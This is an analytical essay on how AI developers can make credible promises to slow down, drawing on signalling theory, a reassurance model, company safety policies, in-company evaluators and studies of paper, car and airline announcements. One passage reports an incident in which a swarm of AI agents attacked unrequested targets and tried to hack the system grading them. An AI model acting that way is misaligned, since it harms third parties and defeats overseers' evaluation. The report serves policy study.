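Political scientists had long recognised two kinds of costly signal. A state can spend something it will never get back, by mobilising troops, for example, or it can tie its hands with a promise that would be damaging to break. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which a state keeps incurring in the future, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can partly recover. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

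| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | AI example | Why an insincere developer might not copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test its models | It expects to break the promise and pay the penalty |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility | Its rivals' trust may be worth less to it than the facility costs |
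| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Lasting checks on how it uses its chips | It has to keep paying for as long as it keeps up the pretence |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund if it keeps its word | A deposit that it loses if it exceeds a limit on training | It expects to lose the deposit |

The first three examples come from CSET. Its own example of a reducible cost is spending on more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A developer may recover that money over time, but it would recover it even if it raced, so a deposit is a better signal of restraint.

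In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* found in three experiments that determined senders were more likely to sink costs, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected, which suggests that senders may expect too much from their signals. Politicians may pay more attention to these signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how much resolve they saw in a leader.

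These results are only a rough guide to promises to slow down, because a developer making such a promise wants to show something close to the opposite of resolve. Evidence on reassurance is limited, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make a country's assurances credible.

### A promise not to abuse overwhelming power

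In the same paper, published in February 2026, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure an adversary that expected it to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The adversary might fear for its survival and start a war to prevent the United States from gaining that advantage, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Patell and Guest call using such an advantage to threaten a country's survival "trampling". They are unsure whether any AI system could make trampling possible, but the adversary's fear would be dangerous either way.

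In the model introduced earlier, the leading state is either aggressive or restrained, and it sends its signal before the rival decides whether to start a war. If there is no war, the leading state gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. In an invented example, each side would lose 20 in a war. If the leading state used its advantage, the rival would lose 100, and the leading state would gain 50 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained.

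If the leading state spends money to prove its good faith, the rival learns nothing about its intentions. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 50 by exploiting its rival. Any gesture too expensive for the aggressive state is therefore also too expensive for the restrained one. Installment costs, which are paid over time, fail for the same reason.

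A promise can be believable if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If an aggressive state would gain 50 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 30 would still leave it 20 ahead, so it would break the promise. With a penalty above 50, it would keep the promise. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would then both make the promise and keep it, so the rival can stay at peace without finding out which type it faces. A large enough deposit works the same way.

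The promise that prevents war in this model therefore reveals nothing about the state's aims, because it gives the state a reason to behave well whatever those aims are. Patell and Guest found an exception in which the promise does distinguish the two types of state. An aggressive state might prefer fighting at once to holding its advantage unused while the rival caught up. If the penalty were also more than 70, that state would refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its type and lead to war.

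Two problems make a sufficient penalty hard to arrange. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is related to Powell's commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the party that made it grows stronger. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Other governments might have no way to punish that country, and American voters might not mind their president breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it.

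The type shift problem is that a restrained state may not stay restrained. New people take office, and the prospect of dominance may change the ones already there. With the numbers above, the rival loses 100 if it stays at peace and is trampled, and 20 if it fights, so it fights once the chance of being trampled passes 20 per cent. A state that is certainly restrained today but has a 25 per cent chance of turning aggressive would not reassure it. This assumes that the state would break its promise after it changed. A penalty big enough to restrain an aggressive state would still work on one that became aggressive later, unless it became greedier than expected.

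### Removing the option

The most complete reassurance would be to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design new superweapons or that refuse to, but both are difficult. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and a system that only did ordinary scientific research could still produce inventions with military uses. A safe system might also help build a successor without the same limits. The adversary would have to believe both that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. Checking the second claim could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

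Most of the measures that Patell and Guest propose for the near future are more modest. The United States could:

- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave
- appoint officials with a record of caution about using force
- give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action
- hold regular talks with adversaries, which would renew its assurances as governments changed

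They don't expect any one of these to be enough, but think several together might be. Some could also backfire. For example, new rules for secret weapons programmes might reassure an adversary about how the United States would use AI weapons, but also lead it to conclude that the United States would soon have them.

Some of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would require the United States to put something valuable at risk. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. This avoids a problem with ordinary deposits, which a patient aggressor could collect before attacking. To address the power shift problem, they suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also consider weapons that can fire only in response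 to an attack, and a mechanism that would automatically disable American military assets after a first strike. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar trigger, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

An adversary is easier to reassure if it is unsure that the danger exists. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, and 70 per cent sure that, if so, the United States would get it first. It will then stay at peace as long as it puts the chance that an American government with that advantage would trample it below about 41 per cent. If it were certain of both points, that chance would have to be below 20 per cent. Reassurance is also easier if the adversary expects to catch up later, because American restraint would need to last only until then.

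### How companies differ from states

Where a state might start a preventive war, a company can speed up its work, which does it far less harm. A company might therefore act on doubts that a state would tolerate. But it also has less to lose than a state that fears conquest, and in the model only the ratio between the harm from acting and the potential loss matters, so companies are not clearly harder to reassure.

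Spending money to prove good faith can also work better between companies than between states. In the stag hunt used earlier, a developer that prefers mutual restraint gets −0.5 if both sides race and 0 if neither does, so it would pay up to 0.5 to convince a rival that was racing only out of fear. A committed racer gains only 0.05 when its rival holds back, so it would not send a signal that cost 0.1, and the rival could tell the two apart. But if racing alone were worth 0.8 to the committed racer, it would pay up to 0.8, more than the sincere developer could justify. A very large prize for finishing first would therefore bring back the problem that states face.

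Companies can also bind themselves more easily, because courts and governments can punish them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) described two versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety. Anthropic endorsed the version that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed the other, which had neither provision. Supporting the stricter version is some evidence that Anthropic expected to meet its requirements. But the law would also have applied to its rivals, so a company might have supported it because it expected them to find compliance harder. Supporting a bill also commits a company to little unless the bill passes.

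The closest a company could come to guaranteeing that it can't race would be to give up something it can't quickly replace, such as a large order of chips or a connection to the electricity grid. Rivals would not need to know its aims if it lacked the means to race, though they might buy what it gave up.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The type shift problem appears in companies' own documents. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals.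 Here's what's changing* (2026) found no mention in them of stepping aside. OpenAI pledged to be open about when and how its principles could change.

The original clause would have been most useful to the leading developer, which could have spent more time on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But the clause would have been difficult to rely on, because OpenAI would have decided whether the leader was careful enough, and would have needed to know a good deal about the leader's progress to judge its chance of success. The leader could hardly have expected OpenAI to stop competing without trusting its rival with that information.

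OpenAI made a different kind of conditional statement in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and safeguards its most capable models. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. A careful competitor could conclude that OpenAI might weaken its safeguards in response to the least careful company in the industry. Because OpenAI said it would announce any such change, the competitor could also be mildly reassured if there was no announcement.

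Anthropic's promise was once much firmer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic would now delay development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant, and would match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic would not pause on its own and wanted any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide so that the "least cautious" developers could not catch up. Amodei nevertheless announced the training delay discussed earlier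 on 30 November.

If a developer promises to delay only while it leads, a rival can end the delay by catching up. The promise therefore reassures rivals that are far behind but does little to reassure those that are close. If two companies made the same promise, neither would slow down if each believed the other was ahead, and both would if each believed it was ahead itself. In the second case, a published ranking could lead the company that was actually behind to stop delaying.

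Simpler conditions, such as "we will slow down if they will", suit a stag hunt with two developers. A fearful rival that believes the promise expects the other developer to match its restraint. An opportunistic rival has less to gain than it would from an unconditional promise, because the other developer will speed up again as soon as it notices the rival racing. If the rival can hide its progress for several months, the conditional promise loses much of its advantage over an unconditional one.

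Such a promise is less likely to hold when there are more competitors. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer holds back if it thinks its chance of being left behind is below 47 per cent. Suppose that each rival independently has a 20 per cent chance of racing, and that one racer is enough to leave everyone else behind. With two rivals, the chance that at least one will race is 36 per cent, so the developer holds back. With three, it is 49 per cent, so the developer races, even though it thinks each rival will probably keep its word. A promise to slow down if most of the leading companies did so would still hold if one company defected, but only if the developer could tolerate that company getting ahead.

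Whether a conditional promise calms rivals depends partly on what they expected before. In February 2026, rivals that had trusted Anthropic to pause alone learned that its restraint was less dependable than it had seemed. Rivals lost no reassurance if they had never believed a company would stop while its competitors carried on, and they may have found the weaker promise easier to believe.

The conditions must also be clear enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. If a company judges for itself whether a risk is significant and whether the company is in the lead, it can abandon a promised delay without obviously breaking its word.

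### A costly delay that few people saw

In 2022, Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* used this decision as an example of a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up revenue that it could not recover later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed this as an installment cost and thought it made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

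Toner and her colleagues contrasted Anthropic's signal with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a detailed report on the model's risks. Researchers thought well of the system card, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a signal. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic, although she and her colleagues were writing for policymakers, not advising companies.

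Few rivals could have taken Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a signal of its intentions at the time. In a 2026 podcast that NDTV reported, Amodei said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, and that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". Those companies learned that Anthropic was holding back, but also how good its models were. Everyone else had only Anthropic's later account. ChatGPT set off a rush despite the delay.

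The delay is still some evidence of Anthropic's aims in 2022. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei thought Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Few people could see this sacrifice, so a company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to make it. But Anthropic might have had another reason to wait, such as doubts about whether the product was ready.

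Some people also thought Anthropic had promised more than it had. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post on a later model, reported that Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic had never made this a firm public commitment, and people who followed the company closely disagreed about how widely known it had been. A promise this vague doesn't bind the company, because the company can deny having made it.

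Anthropic's next well-known decision to hold back a model was far more public. On 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking abilities made a general release irresponsible. It gave access only to selected technology partners, then released the model with added guardrails about two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in between and called the company "hellbent on racing everyone".

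If holding back a model attracts customers and investors, an insincere developer will do it too. Marcus's point therefore makes Anthropic's decision weaker evidence of restraint than the 2022 delay, though it does not show that Anthropic was bluffing, since sincere developers can also profit from caution. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that outside observers had similarly linked Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown to its plans to go public. Chinese developers that share this suspicion may see Anthropic's statements as marketing.

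### What evaluators inside a company can check

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company let an outside organisation such as METR embed evaluators in it. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called embedding them "the key step" for making promises to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

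For its statement of intent to be useful to rivals, a developer would first have to express it as a rule that someone can check. An evaluator could test a promise not to start a training run above a certain size before a certain date, but not a promise to be careful. Evaluators with enough access could compare the rule with the developer's records of chip use, training schedule and internal plans, talk to the staff who do the work, and report whether the developer had complied.

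At present, outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises to the American government. Anthropic got credit for reporting its safety test results, because anyone could read them. It got none for empowering its trust and safety team, because the researchers found no relevant evidence. The team may have had plenty of influence, but a public document can't easily show that. An evaluator working inside the company could find out whether people there listened to the team.

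Better detection raises the expected loss from breaking a promise. Suppose a developer would gain 30 by secretly starting a training run early, but would lose 60 in trust and business if people found out. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, it expects to lose 12 and starts the run. If evaluators raise the chance to 80 per cent, it expects to lose 48 and waits. Like the penalties in Patell and Guest's model, better detection works whether or not the developer is sincere. Agreeing to admit evaluators is also a signal, since they are a greater nuisance to a company that plans to break its promises, though careful companies may also be reluctant because they have trade secrets to protect.

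Early warning helps rivals even if they never learn what the developer wants, because a rival that hears of a broken promise within days can respond before it falls far behind. If early warning cut the penalty for being left behind in the stag hunt from 1 to 0.7, a developer would hold back until it thought its rival was 69 per cent likely to race, instead of 47 per cent.

Evaluators can't show what a company will do next year. If its directors change their minds in private, evaluators may find no sign of it until the company acts. They can report that a company has not started a training run, but may not know whether it is waiting out of caution or because its new chips are late. They would also struggle to rule out secret work elsewhere, such as on computers a partner had rented for the company. Patell and Guest's problem of proving that no hidden systems exist applies here too, and solving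 it would require records from chip owners and data centres as well as from the developer.

A rival also has to trust the evaluators. If the company chooses them, pays them or can remove them, they may be slow to report bad news. Ending their access would at least alert rivals, provided the evaluators were free to announce it. Foreign competitors may need more assurance. A Chinese developer has little reason to trust an American evaluator's word about an American company, and would probably want to send its own evaluator. Few companies would want someone chosen by a rival present while they plan their next model.

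## What happened when firms announced their investment plans

For decades, companies in older industries have announced their plans in public, where competitors can read them. Economists have measured what rivals did next in the paper, car and airline industries.

### Announcements of expansion

Paper companies sometimes announce new mills and machines that they never build. Christensen and Caves (1997) studied why in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*. They used records that began in 1977 to track whether companies finished or abandoned the projects they had announced in eleven branches of the North American industry.

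A company has already allowed for the projects it expects from rivals, so Christensen and Caves looked at surprises, meaning projects that rivals announced over the following year beyond the number the company could have expected. They also accounted for growth in demand and how busy existing mills were. In their supplementary results, each surprise raised a company's odds of abandoning its own project by about 25 per cent, or by about 63 per cent if they counted only projects in the same region. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of abandoning its project, one surprise would raise that chance to 24 per cent, or to 29 per cent if the rival's project was in the same region.

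These averages combine opposite results. Surprises led companies to abandon projects only in the less concentrated branches, where many firms competed. In the concentrated branches, where a few firms dominated, surprises made companies more likely to finish what they had started. One possible reason is that a small firm in a crowded market loses little by withdrawing, whereas a large one would lose customers to a rival it knows well and might encourage that rival to announce more. Another is that all the firms got good news about demand at once, which led them to announce new projects and finish old ones. Shared good news can't explain why firms in the less concentrated branches abandoned projects, so the evidence that announcements deterred rivals there is stronger than the evidence that firms matched their rivals in the concentrated branches. But the concentrated branches are the closer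 comparison for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

The odds of abandonment were about 30 times higher for projects announced without a date. A record of finishing earlier projects made no clear difference, although Christensen and Caves had no information on what companies had done before 1977. Small firms announced more than their share of projects and were more likely to abandon them.

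American carmakers announced their plans much more regularly. The trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* published how many cars each company planned to build in a given month, starting up to six months ahead and revising the figures until the month ended. For *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1999), Doyle and Snyder collected nearly 7,000 of these plans from 1965 to 1995. The journal printed every company's figures in the same issue, so no company could react to its rivals' figures until the next revision. Doyle and Snyder compared each revision with the rivals' previous plans, allowing for the company's own previous plan and the time of year.

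The table shows how many cars a company added to its next plan when a rival had planned 1,000 more.

| Rival that planned 1,000 more cars | Company that responded | Change in its second plan | Change in its later plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | General Motors | +196 | +414 |
| General Motors | Ford | +32 | +53 |
| Chrysler | Ford | +86 | +104 |
| Ford | Chrysler | +39 | +203 |
| General Motors | Chrysler | −7 | −10 |

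The figures in the last row, and the 39 above them, are too small to distinguish from zero. The rest are positive. General Motors was about twice the size of Ford, so its first response means it raised its plan by about 1 per cent when Ford's was 10 per cent higher. Production also responded. When General Motors planned 1,000 more cars a month ahead, Ford built 86 more.

The entry models described earlier predict the opposite, because in them a firm that expects more competition produces less. Doyle and Snyder explain the difference by arguing that a plan reveals what a company believes about demand. If Ford expects strong demand, General Motors can expect it too. A high plan could also reveal something about Ford alone, such as lower costs, and General Motors should then build fewer cars.

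Doyle and Snyder used strikes as a check, because a strike disrupts one company's production but is little evidence of how many people want cars. When a strike reduced Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, General Motors built about 33,000 more, whereas it cut back when Ford planned to build fewer cars.

Doyle and Snyder acknowledge that General Motors may have learned nothing from Ford's plan and instead heard the same news as Ford from its own dealers between one issue of the journal and the next. They argue that one company being better informed could not explain why Ford and General Motors each responded to the other. But the two companies could have taken turns hearing the news first. Doyle and Snyder could not rule out collusion either, since colluding carmakers would also tell each other about demand.

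Whatever the cause, they concluded that no carmaker could have frightened its rivals into building less by publishing a high plan. Production fell about 6 per cent short of the plans on average, at least partly because of bad weather, strikes and missing parts. If AI developers read each other's spending plans in the same way, a very large plan would lead rivals to believe that customers want more AI, and to spend more themselves.

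### Announcements of restraint

The nearest thing to evidence on statements of restraint comes from airlines. In the 2000s and 2010s, executives at US airlines often talked about "capacity discipline", meaning not adding too many seats. They did so on earnings calls, where listed companies discuss their quarterly results with analysts and journalists, and rivals could listen too.

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether talking about "capacity discipline" on earnings calls helped airlines to cut seats together. They gathered 520 call transcripts from eleven airlines for 2002 to 2016. Software found the calls that used the exact phrase and picked out another 248 that linked capacity to demand or the economy. All three authors read those 248 and counted the 105 that they agreed expressed the same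 idea. The older network airlines, such as American, Delta and United, raised it in 41 per cent of their calls, while low-cost airlines rarely did.

An airline makes the same public statements for all its routes but faces different competitors on different routes. Suppose Delta and United both talk about capacity discipline and American does not. If this talk helps them coordinate cuts, Delta should cut seats on the routes it shares only with United but not on those it shares with American. Aryal and colleagues made this comparison for every airline in every quarter, using monthly government data on seats. A general fall in Delta's business would affect both kinds of route, so it could not explain the difference.

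When all the network airlines on a route had talked about capacity discipline, each airline there offered about 2 per cent fewer seats over the next three months. That is roughly 240 of the 11,800 seats a month that a network airline offered on a typical route. The drop was about half the size of the average change in seats on comparable routes without such talk, which was 3.7 per cent.

Whether the number of seats fell depended on who else was talking. This counts against the alternative explanation that executives were simply telling investors the truth about their own plans, because the number should then have fallen regardless.

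| Network airlines on the route that talked about capacity discipline | Change in an airline's seats |
|---|---|
| All of them | −2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.7% |
| All except one | No clear change |
| All except the airline itself | No clear change |
| The airline itself, with no competitors on the route | No clear change, or +2.6% |

The fourth row is also evidence against the explanation that fits the carmakers. If the airlines had been sharing news about weak demand, an airline that stayed silent should have learned it from the others and cut its seats too.

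Average fares rose by about 0.6 per cent on routes where all the airlines had talked, mostly because low-cost airlines charged more, so passengers probably lost out. But the result is somewhat fragile, because it disappears when routes are defined as pairs of cities instead of pairs of airports. This is apparently because New York and Washington have three airports each, and the result returns when those two cities are excluded. Aryal and colleagues also warn against treating their estimates as proof of collusion, because airlines choose when to talk.

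One statement they quote closely resembles the conditional promises that AI developers have discussed. In 2008, Alaska Airlines said the industry needed "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers in any given market". The airline said it would make some cuts, see what its competitors did, and reverse the cuts if it lost ground.

### What a rival learns from an announcement

If an AI developer announces that it will buy half as many chips next year, a rival may conclude that customers are losing interest and cut its own plans, as the carmakers did. Or it may raise them to serve the customers the developer can't, as General Motors did when Ford's workers were on strike. It may also take the announcement as an invitation to slow down, and wait to see whether the other developers accept.

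Outsiders can partly tell these cases apart by what happens afterwards. News about demand matters even if only one company announces it. An invitation, like the airlines' talk, has little effect until all the relevant companies have responded. If rivals move in the opposite direction, they are probably treating the announcement as a sign that the company is claiming part of the market or giving it up.

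The developer can try to control how rivals interpret its slowdown by giving its reasons. Saying that its chips are late encourages rivals to take its customers, while saying that demand is weak encourages them to cut back. If it says that it is slowing down for safety, rivals learn that demand may be as strong as ever, which makes taking its customers more attractive to an opportunist. Safety is also the reason most likely to sound like an invitation to slow down too.

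### When restraint becomes evidence of collusion

Such invitations are legally dangerous. American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to produce less but forbids competitors to agree to do so, and public statements can serve as evidence of an agreement. In July 2015 the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether four airlines had colluded to limit seats. Passengers sued the same airlines, quoting executives' remarks from earnings calls, and American and Southwest later settled. Doyle and Snyder mention an earlier case that ended in 1994 with a settlement that stopped several airlines from announcing future prices through computer reservation systems. They note that American precedents on sharing information are unclear.

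On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs hoped to represent subscribers nationwide. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow down and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was Amodei's essay of 12 September endorsing a slowdown and the favourable replies that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the same day. They also cited the July statement in which employees had asked governments to act.

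The subscribers objected to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Much of the case is therefore likely to depend on whether four public statements in one day amount to an agreement. If AI developers respond as airlines did, statements are most likely to change what rivals do when every important competitor makes one, which is also when the statements look most like an agreement.

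Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between the companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the companies could start the work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. A waiver was always likely to be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had told a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks.

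A more modest option is a safe harbour, a description of conduct that regulators promise not to challenge. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, several antitrust experts called for the return of safe harbours. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Safe harbours of this kind might not cover a slowdown. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wanted them for testing models and for sharing information about cyberattacks and misuse. But it said that sharing information about future prices, output and innovation plans "should remain highly suspect". The date of a developer's next training run is an innovation plan. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in keeping the largest developers from coordinating, but its distinction is conventional in antitrust law. Companies could probably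 get permission to compare safety tests long before they could compare training schedules.

### Why legal risk makes statements vaguer

Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from working together on safety even when doing so would clearly help. The same risk affects what they say in public. The statements in the table are invented, and the last column is a rough judgement, not legal advice.

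| Statement | What rivals learn | Could a plaintiff call it an offer to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI companies should take more care." | Almost nothing | Not easily |
| "Congress should make every developer slow down." | What the developer says it wants | Not easily |
| "We are delaying our next training run by two months." | Its plan and part of its schedule | Perhaps, if rivals soon announce similar delays |
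| "We will delay by two months if our competitors do." | What would persuade it to slow down | Very easily |

A cautious lawyer would prefer the first two, but the fourth is the most useful to a frightened rival in a stag hunt, and the third is the easiest for an outside evaluator to check. Legal risk therefore discourages the statements most likely to calm a race between fearful companies, and encourages developers to address the government instead of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Both carry less legal risk than an offer to competitors, though he may well have chosen them for other reasons.

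If AI developers resemble paper companies, plans without a date are much less likely to be carried out, so rivals have good reason to discount them even when the company is sincere. Vagueness is also not a reliable legal defence. Airline passengers sued over the phrase "capacity discipline", even though it specifies no route, date or number of seats. The phrase may have worked because everyone in the industry knew what it meant.

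Listed companies also have a duty to keep investors informed. Aryal and colleagues point out that securities rules encourage executives to talk openly about their plans, while antitrust law makes it risky to do so where competitors can hear. Publicly traded AI developers will face the same conflict every quarter. An analyst may well ask when the next model is due, and an honest answer could be cited in an antitrust complaint.

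### The size of the prize

Firms in these industries were not racing to be first. When a paper company finished a new project, its share of the market rose by less than one per cent on average. An airline that didn't hold back when the others did could sell some extra seats on a few routes for a few months. AI developers may be competing for far more. Karpf noted that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, was boasting of a "$30 trillion total addressable market", the revenue available if it won every possible customer. That figure is a sales pitch, but even one per cent of it would be $300 billion.

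The airlines probably had so little to gain from not cooperating that their announcements could influence what they did. AI developers expect gains so large that similar announcements could fail even if they were sincere.

Airlines could also recover quickly from misjudging each other. If a competitor added seats, an airline could add its own within weeks, as Alaska Airlines threatened to do. An AI developer that holds back by mistake might never catch up. It would also take longer to discover the mistake, because it can't look up what a competitor is training the way anyone can look up how many seats an airline offers.

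The car study may apply better to AI developers, because its result depends on what companies learn from each other's plans and not on trust. Carmakers learned about demand, and AI developers can learn about both demand and the technology, since a company that commits $50 billion to a larger training run presumably has some reason to think larger models will be better. A rival that had doubted this would then have two reasons to spend more, one from what it learned about demand and one from what it learned about the technology.

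## The slowdown statements of 2026 and what rival AI developers did next

US airlines cut seats only on routes where every network airline had talked about capacity discipline. AI developers nearly met that condition on 12 September 2026, when the leaders of the four biggest companies all backed slower development. The companies' actions over the next twelve weeks are some of the best evidence so far on how they respond to each other's statements of intent. The evidence is messy, because the same companies were also dealing with security incidents, an election and a record share sale, and outsiders cannot see most of their chip orders or training schedules.

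### Four leaders in nine hours

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. They did not ask their own companies to slow down. The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind and several of Anthropic's founders, so each company could see that senior people at its rivals wanted the option of a slowdown.

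John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because he thought it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters if developers are in a stag hunt, where each holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. But employees don't set their companies' training schedules. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

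Amodei had signed too, and in September he proposed that the companies themselves slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was an incident that became public in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI start-up Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

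Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. According to Berkowitz, Musk quoted it on X an hour later and wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, although "the details need working through".

None of these replies included a date, a limit or a condition, so nobody could later check whether the companies had kept to them. A company could make such a statement without slowing down, and each stood to gain if the others did slow down. Musk's reply was probably the most informative, because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown and his rivals knew that he didn't endorse them automatically. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told his employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. It is a little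 harder to be insincere with employees than in a post on X, because they would notice if nothing changed.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". By regulatory capture he meant getting rules that suited the companies. In effect he was asking for a signal of sincerity, because a company that only wanted the government to hold back its competitors would not slow down by itself. But refusing would not have proved bad faith, because a developer in a stag hunt that feared its rivals would keep going wouldn't slow down by itself either, even if it sincerely wanted everyone to.

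### Pauses that began before the essay

OpenAI had started slowing down before any of this. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, and delayed a wider release. Astra had proved much better at hacking than earlier models and might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help.

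Ten days later, OpenAI explained itself in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which named the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities as signs of growing risk. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety.

So 25 days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI was already describing its own restraint as pacing. The essay cannot have caused that restraint, but the restraint may have influenced the essay, because calling for a slowdown is less risky for a company when a close rival has already stopped some of its work.

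The length of Astra's delay is unclear. Gibson wrote that OpenAI had postponed the model's launch again in the week before the essay to strengthen safeguards. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* came out the day after OpenAI announced the model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI announced Astra before most people could use it.

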